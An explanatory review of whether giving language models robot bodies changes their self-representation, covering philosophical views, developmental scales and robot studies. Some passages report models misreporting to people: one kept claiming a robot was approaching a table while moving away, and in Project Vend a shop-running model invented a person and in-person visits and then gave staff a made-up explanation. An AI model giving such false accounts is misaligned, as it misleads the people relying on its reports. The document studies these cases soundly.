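# Whether giving language models robot bodies changes their self-representation

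## What self-representation means and how a language model gets a robot body

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on a vast amount of it. Since about 2022, roboticists have been connecting these models to robots. This raises the question of whether a body changes how the system represents itself, including whether it can predict the results of its own actions and tell its body from its surroundings. Self-representation here means any information in a system that stands for the system itself, whether or not the system is conscious. The system may state this information in words, use it to control movement, or only encode it in its internal states.

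An early problem was that a language model's plan could rely on abilities the robot lacked. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes a language model at the University of Southern California that, when planning a cooking task, would include steps such as setting the microwave timer for five minutes, even though the robot had no ears to hear it. The model had learned from what people write about doing things, and people can hear a timer. Google's SayCan system addressed the problem by giving its language model a written list of simple behaviours the robot could perform, and the model picked each next step from that list.

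*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson et al., 2025) let models normally used for chat, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, steer a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. The models could use commands to drive a given distance, rotate by a given angle, take a photo, view a map, dock at the charger or send a message. At each step, the model received the latest images and readings, wrote out some reasoning and chose one command, which the robot carried out before the next step. The researchers used the system prompt, a short opening text, to name the robot Andon-E, give it the job of office manager and explain that it had no arms but could carry whatever people put on its tray.

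The same network can therefore produce a chat answer and then a 45-degree turn. Its description of itself could differ between the two settings. A chat model asked "what are you?" will usually answer that it is software without a body, whereas Andon-E is told in writing that it has a body before it does anything. Its ability to predict the results of its own movements could differ too. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 had three packages in view and turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, wrote that it had overshot, and then made two 90-degree turns to the left, so the robot ended up facing 135 degrees away from its starting direction. Its next note read "I'm lost!" The model could also differ in where it places the boundary between the robot and the office, such as whether it would treat a tray at the edge of a photograph as part of itself or as furniture.

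### The minimal self

Gallagher (2000), in *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, distinguishes a narrative self from a minimal self. People build the narrative self out of the stories that they and others tell about them. He defines the minimal self as "a consciousness of oneself as an immediate subject of experience, unextended in time". A language model has plenty of material for a narrative self, since telling stories is close to what it learned to do. The minimal self is the harder case, and the one to which a body might be relevant.

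Researchers usually split the minimal self into body ownership, which means treating a particular body or limb as one's own, and sense of agency, which means treating a movement or its result as caused by oneself. The two normally occur together when you act. But when someone pushes you from behind, you have no doubt that the moving body is yours, even though you did not cause the movement.

Gallagher adopts a mechanism from the psychologist Chris Frith that could produce both the sense of agency and the sense of ownership. When the brain issues a motor command, it sends a copy to a forward model, a process that predicts the state the movement will lead to. If the prediction matches the intention, the person has a sense of agency before any feedback from the limb arrives. If the feedback then matches as well, the person has a sense of ownership. If only the forward part of the mechanism failed,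 the person would feel that they were moving but not that they were causing the movement, which is roughly what some patients with schizophrenia report.

De Haan and de Bruin (2010), in *Reconstructing the minimal self*, dispute so sharp a split between ownership and agency. They argue that Gallagher's own examples show the two influencing each other, and they prefer a gradual reading with various blends of both. Work on robots also tends to blur the distinction. Hafner, Loviken and colleagues (2020), in *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, propose as a first approximation that the lower a robot's error in predicting the consequences of its own actions, the stronger its sense of agency and body ownership, so one number measures both. Anyone can compute this number, but it is an obviously flawed measure because a robot that hardly moves will predict the consequences of its actions almost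 perfectly.

Gallagher's definitions require a conscious subject, and he notes that building a minimal self in a robot would mean dropping that requirement. For robots, then, "ownership" and "agency" are best read functionally, as telling the robot's own body from other bodies and the events it caused from other events. Hafner and colleagues leave open whether even full access to a robot's internal states could show that it has experiences.

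Proprioception is information about the position and movement of one's own body parts, which in a robot means chiefly joint angles. Gallagher describes experiments on people who get no proprioception from an arm and have to rely on sight. When shown a video of someone else's arm, they may say "I am moving my arm to the left" and be wrong about whose arm it is. Andon-E's situation is similar. When it rotated, the language model received a line of text confirming that the turn had succeeded, along with some photographs.

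### Rochat's levels as a scale

To grade self-awareness, experimenters often borrow a scale from child development. *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life* (Rochat, 2003) describes five levels, plus a level zero, by how a child reacts to a mirror after someone has secretly put a sticker on the child's forehead.

| Level | Name | Reaction to the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confusion | Takes the reflection for more of the world, like a bird flying into the glass |
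| 1 | Differentiation | Picks up that the movements it sees match the movements it feels |
| 2 | Situation | Explores how its felt body relates to the image out there on the surface |
| 3 | Identification | Recognises "me" and reaches for the sticker on its own forehead |
| 4 | Permanence | Also recognises itself in old photographs and films |
| 5 | Self-consciousness | Considers how it looks to others, with embarrassment or pride |

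Rochat calls levels 0 to 2 implicit and levels 3 to 5 explicit. Level 1 doesn't require a mirror. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) reports that newborns turn their heads towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it comes from someone else as when it comes from their own hand. Children reach level 5 by about age four or five.

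*Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) uses the scale to grade a language model that guessed what it was from a wheeled robot's sensors. In children, each level rests on the ones below, so we can presume that children who reach for the sticker learned long before to match the movement they see with the movement they feel. But a language model can write "I am a wheeled robot" because its prompt contains those words, without having reached even level 1, so a high grade for that sentence doesn't imply that the model has reached the lower levels.

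### Three ways of joining a model to a robot

In the simplest arrangement, the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay frozen while it controls the robot. Software turns sensor readings into text and images, the model answers with a command, and other software turns the command into motion. Butter-Bench works this way. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested many more bodies, including a pendulum, a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, at several levels of command. At the lowest level, the model set motor torques directly. At higher levels, it wrote a control program in Python or sent speed and direction to a ready-made walking controller. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, has built a test in which leading language models control a simulated humanoid through ten household and industrial tasks.

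A frozen model may well have general information about robots from its training text, but any information about this particular robot has to be in its input: the system prompt, the list of commands, the sensor readings, the transcript of what it has done so far, or an outside memory that software feeds back to it. The network's internal states encode some of this while it computes the next command, but they do not persist once the input is gone. When Berman and colleagues shortened the transcripts of long runs, they found that if they dropped the opening turn, only a few lines of text, the models stopped following basic conventions and began to loop. They therefore kept the first ten turns in every condition. Sharrock and colleagues cleared the transcript between tasks, so Andon-E began each task with no record of any earlier movement.

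The second arrangement changes the network itself. Engineers start with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, and train it further on robot data so that it outputs movements. The result is a vision-language-action model (VLA). Each training example usually pairs a camera image and an instruction with the movement a robot made, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's output close to that movement. The weights could then come to encode facts about the body, such as how far the arm reaches, which the model could use across tasks without a prompt stating them. But the network might learn only which movement goes with which picture, without representing the arm itself.

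Commercial robots often combine these two arrangements. Sharrock and colleagues explain that companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model as an "orchestrator", which plans and handles social behaviour, and a VLA below it as an "executor", which produces the gripper positions and joint angles. When someone asks such a robot about its arm, the answer may come from a different network than the one that moves the arm.

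The language model and the robot's controller can also disagree. Berman and colleagues paired language models with a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement of a robot arm for the language model to accept, edit or replace. On 40 standard tasks, every pairing did substantially worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in most of their tests, did worse here than two older Claude models because it overrode good proposals too often. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all, Mythos Preview solved a significant portion.

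In the third arrangement, a separate network learns a model of the robot's body from the robot's own movements, with no language model involved. Hafner and colleagues describe one that Lang, Schillaci and Hafner built in 2018 for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao moved its arm in front of its camera, and the network learned to predict the next camera image from the arm's joint positions and the motor command. This is a forward model much like the one in Gallagher's account, except that it outputs images. The researchers used its predictions to fade the arm out of the camera image, which made the object behind it easier to see. In related work, a large prediction error was used as a sign that someone else had caused a movement. Later visual self-models instead learn which points in space the robot's body occupies.

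Researchers know where a network like this stores information about the body, because representing the body is all it does. It cannot describe itself, which makes it a useful comparison for the other two arrangements, since none of its abilities can come from text about robots.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have only been able to study the human self indirectly. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible fake hand in time with the participant's hidden real one, and the participant may come to feel that the fake hand is theirs. Researchers can ask about the feeling, or measure how far the participant's estimate of the real hand's position shifts towards the fake one. Even brain imaging only approximates the underlying process, as Georgie and colleagues point out, whereas researchers can inspect a robot's processing directly. For robots, they can therefore study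 what the system says about itself, what it can do with information about its body, and what its internal states encode.

Self-reports are the easiest evidence to collect and to over-interpret. During the development of Butter-Bench, a charging dock malfunctioned while the robot's battery was low. After repeated orders to dock, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced pages of text in which it wrote that the system had achieved consciousness, diagnosed "docking anxiety", and composed a musical about the dock. The 19% battery reading in those pages was real, but the rest was confabulation, meaning claims about oneself made without evidence, and it reads like a pastiche of science fiction and stage comedy. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models.

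Performance is harder to fake, but it can come from software other than the language model. The TurtleBot has its own software for mapping, planning paths and avoiding obstacles, so reaching the kitchen without hitting a chair is weak evidence that the language model represents the robot's width.

Researchers examine a network's internal states by recording its activity and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some fact about the body from that activity, such as a joint angle. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the network uses it, researchers remove an input or a component and see what stops working, a method called ablation.

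These kinds of evidence can disagree, as a robot's behavior near stairs shows. In early tests, Sharrock and colleagues found that the model steered their wheeled robot towards stairs, but began to avoid them once it was told that it was a wheeled robot. On another occasion, the model recognized some stairs as a hazard and set out to warn the staff, but it moved closer to take a picture and drove off the edge. Nobody measured its internal states, which may have contained a decent estimate of the distance to the edge that did not affect the drive command, or no estimate at all.

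A model can also misreport its robot's movement. Berman and colleagues watched older models steer a four-legged robot past the table it was meant to reach and keep reporting that it was getting closer as it moved farther away.

### What a claim of change requires

The claim that a body *changes* a model's self-representation requires a comparison, either of the same model with and without the body or of one model before and after training on it. The staircase episode is not a comparison of the first kind, because the robot had wheels the whole time and only the text changed. It shows that a sentence about a body can alter behaviour. It also suggests that the model had not learned it was on wheels just from controlling the robot.

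A proper experiment would give the model the same prompt and questions with and without live sensors and working motors. A deliberately false prompt would also help. If the prompt describes a wheeled robot as having legs, the experimenter can see whether the model's answers match the prompt or the sensor data.

The connection between model and robot also has to stay fixed. Berman and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the gripper camera's view to read off the object and the distance at any point. Its success rate on a set of ten manipulation tasks rose from 6% to 32%, with the same weights and the same arm. If a study changed the body and the tools together, researchers could easily mistake the effect of better tools for a better understanding of the body.

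Comparing a model before and after training requires knowing which model the training started from. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind tuned for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 27% on Butter-Bench, against 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores can't be treated as a before-and-after comparison because Google DeepMind does not specify which Gemini model it tuned, and the tuned model's response time is closer to that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model also had only five attempts per task. On the full butter delivery, three of the tuned model's five failures came from asking too many clarifying questions, which has little to do with having a body. Even with a known starting model, a careful experimenter would want a third version given the same amount of extra training on something other than robots, since any further training can shift how a model describes itself.

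## The main answers and the arguments for them

Researchers disagree about what such a comparison would find, and much of the disagreement predates robots run by language models. Five answers recur, and they lead people to expect different results from the same experiments. Some are compatible. For example, a person could believe both that a bodily self requires a predictive model of the body and that no existing robot has the right kind of body.

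### The sensorimotor view

The most optimistic answer comes from developmental robotics, whose researchers build robots that learn somewhat as infants do. They assume that an agent acquires a minimal self by moving and sensing. *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots* (2020) follows the psychologists Verschoor and Hommel in holding that the minimal self is "empirically derived from sensorimotor experience". An infant moves, senses what follows, and gradually learns which part of the world moves when it tries to move.

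In humans this starts before birth. Georgie and colleagues cite observations of foetuses opening their mouths before their hands arrive, from as early as 19 weeks. They list three kinds of behaviour as necessary for a sense of ownership and agency to emerge: exploratory "body babbling", self-touch and reaching for a goal. Self-touch is especially informative because one movement produces a sensation in two places, the hand and the part of the body it touches.

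*Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* lists three requirements for a robot to develop a self. The robot must explore, preferably by choosing the movements it is learning from fastest rather than those that are merely new. It must keep an internal representation of its body and update it as the body changes. It must also simulate, predicting what a command will do before the result comes in.

Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, reduce the problem to two questions that a robot should be able to answer: "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" They argue that a learner with no prior idea of where its body ends might find out because the effects of its commands on its own body are the easiest to predict, so it will learn those first and the effects on its surroundings later. They look for outward signs, such as a robot misjudging the position of its hand under the same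 conditions as people do, and deliberately leave out conscious experience.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues carry this programme over to language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A minimal self requires self-recognition, which means telling oneself apart from the environment and keeping a coherent representation of one's own body.
2. Self-recognition counts as emergent if it arises from sensorimotor interaction rather than from explicit programming.
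3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with access to a wheeled robot's sensors and a record of its own earlier guesses, came to describe itself as a mobile indoor robot, although its prompt avoided robotics terms.
4. Sensors, movement and memory can therefore give a language model the foundation of a minimal self.

In this account, the system needs memory to detect movement, because it can register a change only by comparing current readings with earlier ones. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues judge that the system clearly reaches level 2 on Rochat's scale, partly reaches level 3 and shows elements of level 4.

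The study is open to an objection based on the developmental roboticists' own criteria. Its conclusion refers to "movement", but the language model never moved the robot. A separate mapping program drove it while the model read the sensors and wrote down guesses. The model issued no motor commands, so it had no predicted result to compare with the actual one. It could attempt the question "is this my body?", but the correct answer to "did I do it?" was always no. It also didn't choose what to explore.

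Tanaka (2026), in *Aidification of the self*, objects from phenomenology, the philosophical study of first-person experience. Phenomenologists define the minimal self as the way every experience is felt as one's own before any reflection. Tanaka discusses Alter3, a humanoid robot connected to GPT-4 that could judge whether movements in a mirror came from its own commands. Tanaka argues that this is an explicit judgement of agency, whereas the minimal self involves a sense of agency that comes before any judgement, and that an outside observer can't determine whether the robot has this sense.

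Butz and colleagues can accept that last point, since they have already set experience aside. But the distinction matters even for someone interested only in function. A system can make a judgement after the event by comparing two records, whereas the forward model in Gallagher's account makes its prediction before the feedback arrives. A language model might become very good at the judgement without having such a forward model.

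### The prior-knowledge view

A sceptic can accept all the observations in that study and still deny that a self has formed. A language model has already learned from its training text what robots are, what a laser scanner does and what a gym looks like, so it uses the sensor readings to infer what sort of machine would produce them. It could draw the same inference from another robot's logs, and nobody would then say that it had recognised itself. On this view, a body gives the model new inputs and tasks, but its descriptions of itself still come from pretraining, its original training on text and images, and from the prompt.

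Language models also learn in a different order from humans, because they have words like "I" and "my" before they have a body. Georgie and colleagues note that children use these words by their second year, only a few months after acquiring basic language, which suggests that the concept behind the words began forming earlier.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found a similar reversal in their data. They fitted a statistical model to the scores for the system's guesses and found that its account of how it moved depended on its guess about what kind of thing it was, with negligible influence in the other direction. They attribute this to the "vast pre-trained knowledge" that the language model starts with, which is very close to the sceptic's view.

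Tanaka makes the point philosophically, using Maurice Merleau-Ponty's distinction between *spoken speech*, which reuses ready-made meanings, and *speaking speech*, which creates a meaning in the act of expressing something felt. Tanaka classes what present robots say as spoken speech. When Ameca, a social humanoid with an expressive face, says "I", Tanaka considers the word a "detached linguistic placeholder" that doesn't come with an understanding of the robot's mechanical body. Tanaka interprets Alter3's behaviour similarly. In a version of the rubber hand illusion, the robot reacted defensively to a threat to the fake hand, but this may only mean that GPT-4 applied what it had learned about human emotions to a robot's body.

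Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reply that this holds the machine to a human standard. They argue that an infant knows nothing about the world and has to build up a self from movement, but a system that starts with a great deal of knowledge has no reason to build one in the same order. They have a point, and infants don't start with nothing either. Georgie and colleagues explain that genetic factors lay out maps of the body in the sensory and motor areas of the brain, which experience then refines, so prior knowledge can't by itself disqualify a system from having a self-representation.

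Whether the knowledge becomes tied to one particular body seems more important. Suppose someone fits the robot with a longer arm without telling the system. A system that represents *its* arm should start to predict different results from the same commands, while one with only general knowledge about robot arms would keep making the same predictions unless a photograph or a line of text revealed the change.

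The sceptical argument is also strongest for frozen models, because a vision-language-action model's robot data is a second possible source of information about a body.

Tanaka leaves open whether a robot can have a self, but thinks researchers are looking for it in the wrong place. In Tanaka's account, infants come to see themselves as objects through other people. At around nine months, they start to follow a caregiver's gaze and find that they are both looking at the same thing. By about twelve months, they compare their real hand with its reflection. They recognize their face later, because they can't see it directly and have to grasp that the image in the mirror is what others see. Tanaka therefore proposes to develop the robot's self in the *aida*, Japanese for what lies between those who interact. If this is right, a robot alone in a corridor is a poor test case, however good its sensors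 are.

### The self-model view

Other researchers think both sides have paid too much attention to the system's verbal output. They think bodily self-representation is a predictive model of one's own body and does not require language.

The philosophical source is Metzinger (2008), in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, who denies that selves exist as things. He argues that there is only the experience of being a self, which he explains as the content of the brain's model of the whole organism. The brain activates this model when it needs to control the body, for instance on waking up. The theory is easy to apply to machines because parts of the model can function unconsciously, and because the sense that a leg is one's own comes before language or conceptual thought.

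Phantom limbs show that such a model can include a limb the body has lost. After an amputation, some patients still feel the limb and can move it at will. Metzinger suggests that the brain keeps sending motor commands to the missing arm and monitoring them. No feedback arrives to contradict the commands, so the arm stays in the model.

*Synthesizing the temporal self* describes how several aspects of selfhood could come from different predictions. Agency could be the ability to predict what one will sense as a result of moving. Body ownership could come from predicting signals from inside the body and from the joints, and recognizing oneself in a mirror could come from predicting the visual input one produces.

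Applied to robots, the argument is that controlling a body flexibly requires predicting what commands will do to it, which requires information about how that body is put together. Because bodies differ and get damaged, this information has to come from the body's own movements, not from text about bodies in general. A system therefore represents its body to the extent that it has learned a model of how that body is built and how it responds to commands. Hod Lipson's group built the classic example, a four-legged robot shaped like a starfish. Scientific American reports that the robot started with information about its parts but not their arrangement, worked out the arrangement by trial and error, and learned to move again after losing a leg.

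### Metzinger's three orders of embodiment

Metzinger later sorted embodied systems into three orders. *1-3E*, by Lisa Quadt, explains them with a worm, the starfish robot and a waking human.

The worm has first-order embodiment. It moves by exploiting the physical properties of its body, and its nervous system very probably contains no explicit representation of that body. The starfish robot has second-order embodiment. It steers its movements with an unconscious body model, which also lets it represent possible positions without taking them up. A waking human has third-order embodiment, which adds the experience of owning and controlling the body. Each order presupposes the ones below it.

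According to Metzinger, third-order embodiment arises when the content of the body model becomes available throughout the system and joins a single model of the present situation. The person doesn't notice that it is a model, much as one doesn't notice a clean window when looking through it, so Metzinger calls such a state *transparent*.

A six-legged walking machine illustrates the step from the first order to the second. *How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* describes its basic controller, Walknet, which copes with unpredictable ground without any body model because the geometry of the legs and their contact with the ground do part of the computing. An expanded controller, reaCog, is a second-order system because it adds an internal body model and uses that model to plan ahead.

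This means that skilled movement alone doesn't show that a system has a body model. Walknet walks well without one. A vision-language-action model that folds towels neatly could also lack one, which would make it more like the worm than the starfish robot.

The scheme also has no obvious place for a language model that describes its robot correctly but does not use the description to control it. Such a model can describe its body in words, which neither the worm nor the starfish robot can do, but it lacks the body model that defines the second order. The poor fit isn't surprising, because Metzinger designed the scheme to explain how experience rests on bodily processes.

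Quadt (2018), in *First-Order Embodiment, Second-Order Embodiment, Third-Order Embodiment*, finds that Metzinger explains how the third order depends on the second but says much less about how a body model depends on the physical body. Quadt suggests that the body limits what the model can contain. A fish's anatomy, for example, ties it to water. An animal's build determines which movements and sensations it can have, so it gives any model of those sensations its basic structure.

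Quadt also disagrees with Metzinger about what it takes to tell one's own body from other bodies. Metzinger ties this ability to transparency, a property of conscious experience. In *1-3E*, Quadt argues that an unconscious body model is enough. If Quadt is right, a robot could pass a test of this ability without experiencing anything, and the result would still be evidence about its body model.

### Grading self-models from L0 to L5

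Metzinger's orders are too coarse for comparing one robot with another. *Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers engineers a finer scale. It starts from five mechanisms in humans: a representation of the body's layout, a forward model, an inverse model that turns goals into commands, a mechanism for attributing actions to oneself, and a memory of past states. It regroups these into four robot modules (perception, prediction, memory and decision) and describes what the modules can do at each of six levels.

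| Level | Name | What the robot has |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Non-self model | No representation of its body and no memory of its own actions; it reacts to the current input |
| L1 | Basic self-awareness | A static representation of its body, enough to judge reach and collisions; short-term memory; an identity that others assign |
| L2 | Basic self-adaptation | A body representation that feedback keeps up to date; predictions that carry over to new situations; an identity of its own |
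| L3 | Socialized self | A social role, memory of others and some understanding of their intentions |
| L4 | Sustained self-evolution | Goals that it generates itself, and the ability to monitor and revise its own strategies |
| L5 | Full self-awareness | A worldview and ethical values that organise its long-term plans |

The boundary between L1 and L2 is the most relevant one here, because it separates a body description that stays fixed from one that the robot corrects through its own experience. The starfish robot revised its body model after losing a leg, which fits L2, although it had nothing like that level's other features. From L3 upwards, the scale is mostly about social life and values, and it's hard to see what measurement would place a robot at L5.

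Jiang and colleagues also built a robot at L1, and its design shows how little of the body information needs to involve the language model. The system treats the gripper as a pair of hemispheres with a radius of 1.5 cm. From the points that its cameras see near the gripper, it computes a collision risk $R$. A ready-made grasp planner supplies a likelihood $G$ that a grasp will work, and the system then reduces this according to the risk:

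$$F = G \cdot \exp\left(-\beta\,\frac{R^{\gamma}}{1-R+\epsilon}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the predicted chance of success. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly and how steeply collision risk lowers $F$, and $\epsilon$ keeps the calculation numerically stable. With no collision risk, $F$ equals $G$. As $R$ approaches 1, the denominator becomes very small and $F$ falls towards zero.

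The same prediction module includes a large language model, which splits the task into steps and reasons about whether they are feasible. But the gripper's size is in a formula that engineers wrote, and the robot's identity is a label, "Room Cleaner", used to retrieve prepared facts about rubbish and how to grasp it. The scale therefore grades a self-model by what it does, regardless of its origin, while Lipson's approach requires the robot to find out for itself how its body is arranged.

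Critics of the self-model view can grant that body models are useful and still question whether a robot has to learn a separate one. Butz and colleagues share much of Metzinger's outlook, but their mathematical framework does not divide the agent from its environment in advance. The system infers one hidden state that explains its observations, and they propose that the division emerges from this inference. By the same reasoning, a large network trained on enough robot movement might come to represent the robot's arm without a module built for that purpose.

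### The internal-body view

The views so far treat a body as something that moves and senses. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, think this leaves out the more fundamental half. They distinguish *external embodiment*, interacting with the physical world, from *internal embodiment*, continuously modelling one's own internal state. In animals, internal embodiment includes sensing hunger or temperature, and homeostasis, which keeps blood sugar and water balance within narrow limits. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and coauthor of the paper, has long argued that the self grows out of the body's regulation of its own internal state.

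Kadambi and colleagues mainly argue that data from inside the body differ in kind from data about the world. A person can see almost any scene without harm, but body temperature has to stay within a few degrees. In terms of predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs, the brain has to hold its predictions about the inside of the body with greater precision because errors there can be fatal. These signals therefore matter to the organism in a way that a camera image does not. Better cameras and more joints give a robot more of the external kind of data but none of the internal kind. The paper concludes that work on robots alone will not give a language model what a human body gives a human.

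As further evidence, Kadambi and colleagues note that earlier models failed to recognise a human figure in a pattern of moving dots, which people do effortlessly. One model described a slightly rotated version as a constellation. They expect better training to fix many such failures, though, so their argument doesn't depend on these failures.

Their objection applies to present robots rather than to machines as such, since they also suggest how to add what those robots lack. Researchers could give a model internal variables that it has to keep in range, recurrent connections through which it monitors its own state, and tasks that test whether it regulates itself. In one line of work they cite, simulated agents with homeostatic needs helped each other only when one agent's needs were coupled to the other's state.

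The neuroscientist Anil Seth's *biological naturalism* sets a stricter requirement. *Embodiment without Body*, a paper by Ma from the 2025 conference of the Cognitive Science Society, describes it as the view that consciousness depends on a biological foundation, including fine-grained functions that ordinary digital computers may be unable to replicate. If this view is correct, then just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulated need for warmth would not produce an experience of being a body.

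An engineer might answer that robots do have internal states to regulate, since a robot that ignores its falling battery will stop. The battery really was low when Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote its pages about "docking anxiety". But that episode supports Kadambi and colleagues' argument more than the engineer's. The battery level reached the language model as one number among others in its input, and the network would have worked in exactly the same way at 90%. Nothing in the network depended on the battery until shutdown.

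A better answer is that the internal-body argument concerns motivation and feeling more than the representation of a body. The Nao robot that learned to predict the appearance of its own arm had no needs, but its predictions distinguished the arm from the things behind it. Ma mentions research in which heartbeat cues strengthened people's sense of owning a body. This suggests that internal signals contribute to that sense in humans, but not that they are necessary for it. The internal-body view may well be right about what a full human self requires, but a robot might be able to represent its limbs without meeting those requirements.

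### The functional view

Ma argues that a self-representing system may not need a physical body. Ma cites the rubber hand illusion and related experiments in which people come to feel that a virtual body is theirs. These suggest that the sense of owning a body depends on where consistent signals from several senses come together, even if that is outside the biological body. Ma therefore proposes defining a body as the boundary at which a system interacts with the world. Anything that mediates between the system and the world in a consistent and adaptable way could then serve as a body.

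Ma distinguishes two meanings of ownership. *Phenomenological* ownership is the experience that this body is me. *Functional* ownership is a system's ability to tell its own form from the environment, use that form to reach goals, adapt when the form changes or is damaged, and attribute feedback to the right source. The system may also protect its form. Ma argues that an artificial system could have functional ownership without any experience, and accepts that the gap between the two remains a serious problem.

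For functional ownership, a system needs a boundary, a *world model* that represents the environment, and a *self-model* that represents the system's own states, limits and abilities. Together, the two models carry out the kind of comparison that Gallagher describes. The self-model starts an action, and the world model predicts what the system will then sense. A mismatch between the prediction and what the system senses is a reason to revise one model or the other.

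Ma considers an agent with a single sense in a world that contains only what this sense detects. This sense fits the agent's world perfectly, so on some definitions the agent is as embodied as anything could be, but few people would conclude that it must own a body. Ma argues that neither the amount of sensory input nor its fit with the world produces ownership. The agent would also have to model itself and distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. If it did, it could have a rudimentary functional ownership with just one sense.

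One weakness of the functional view is that "boundary" is vague. In *Prerequisites for an Artificial Self*, Hafner and colleagues propose a concept that could make it measurable, the *self-manifold*. This is the region, within the space of all the robot's possible movements and sensations, where the robot predicts the results of its actions well. The self ends where the prediction errors grow, and the region changes as the robot grows or learns new skills. For simplicity, they count only actions that affect the space immediately around the body, so a purely virtual agent would need a different restriction.

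The evidence from illusions is also weaker than it looks, because every participant already had a living body and a brain that had spent years modelling it. The illusions show that such a brain can extend or shift its sense of ownership to an object, but not that this sense can arise without an existing body. Defenders of the internal-body view would add that participants were still receiving signals from inside their own bodies, such as their heartbeat, throughout the experiments.

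If the functional view is correct, moving a character through a simulated building could change a language model's self-representation as much as driving a TurtleBot through a real office, provided the feedback is equally rich. Any change would come from the exchange of commands and results, regardless of whether the robot physically exists.

### Where the views part

Experiments can't settle whether a robot feels anything. They also can't yet test the internal-body view properly because, according to Kadambi and colleagues, nobody has applied internal embodiment in the biological sense to a multimodal language model. The other disagreements are about four questions that evidence can help answer.

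One dispute is whether a model's description of its body depends on its sensors or on prior knowledge. Supporters of the sensorimotor view expect the description to improve as the robot moves and to get worse when the model loses a sensor or its memory. Sceptics expect this too, to some extent, because more evidence improves any guess. The two sides' predictions differ more when the sensors conflict with prior knowledge, as they would under a deliberately false prompt. Another useful test would be to give the model recordings from somebody else's robot. If it says "I am a wheeled robot" just as readily, its original statement was probably an inference from data rather than recognition of itself. Both sources may contribute, with pretraining supplying the list of things the model might be and the sensors narrowing it down.

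Ma and Butz and colleagues both treat a system's ability to track its own movements as central, because a system that can't connect its commands with their results has no basis for a sense of agency, even in the functional sense. A test of this ability is fair only if the model itself issues the commands. The test should also include movements the model did not cause, such as a person pushing the robot, so that the model can't pass by always answering "I did it". Predictions the model makes before the feedback arrives are better evidence than explanations it writes afterwards. Proponents of the self-model view would expect a frozen language model to do badly on this test, except where the transcript states what happened.

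**Whether training on actions changes internal representation.** A vision-language-action model might come to represent its arm, or it might acquire only the kind of skill a first-order system has. As Walknet illustrates, we can't tell which has happened from the model's success at tasks, so the evidence has to come from probes and ablation before and after training. Even a clear change might not show up in what the model says about itself. A sceptic could then accept that the network represents an arm but still maintain that its "I" is the same one it had as a chatbot.

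A system could learn a model of its body separately or as part of a more general predictive model. Lipson's group gave its robot the specific task of modelling itself, and Jiang and colleagues assign self-related functions to dedicated modules. Butz and colleagues expect the division between body and world to emerge inside a more general model. Quadt's argument about anatomy gives some support to the second approach. The body limits which sensations can occur, so a network that becomes good at predicting them should learn something about the body's structure. But if a robot's body never changes during training, the network can treat it as a constant and never represent it as one thing among others that could have been different. Testing for such a representation requires changing the body, for instance by removing a leg or lengthening an arm, and checking whether the system's predictions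 change with it.

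## Can a language model work out from its sensors what body it has?

If a model connected to a robot writes that it is a small machine on wheels, it may have inferred this from its sensors. But language models also describe bodies they don't have, so a correct description is weak evidence that the model used its sensors until we know how easily it will make up a body.

### A body with no sensors behind it

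In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. It had no camera or motors. Its system prompt described it as "a digital agent" and stated that people at Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, would do physical work such as restocking.

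On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent person, at Andon Labs. An employee pointed this out, and in the overnight exchanges that followed, Claudius wrote that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign its first contract. The next morning it offered to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

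The episode ended after the model noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. It gave staff this explanation and stopped claiming to be human.

Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode but notes that the setup was somewhat deceptive, because the model had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The prompt may also have contributed by giving the model a name, an email address, a "home office" and the role of owner. In the text that language models learn from, anyone with all of these is a person, who would presumably wear clothes. No sensor reading suggested a blazer, and the prompt contradicted the claim. One episode in a month can't show how common such claims are, but it does show that a model can give a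 detailed and fairly stable account of its body from text alone, and it could arrive at a correct account the same way.

### The Madrid experiment

In the most detailed test of whether a model can do better, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues in Madrid had Gemini 2.0 Flash guess what it was from a wheeled robot's data. *Embodied Artificial Cognition*, Dellibarda Varela's (2025) master's thesis on the same experiment, gives the full prompt and scoring rules, so readers can check what the model could have learned and from which source.

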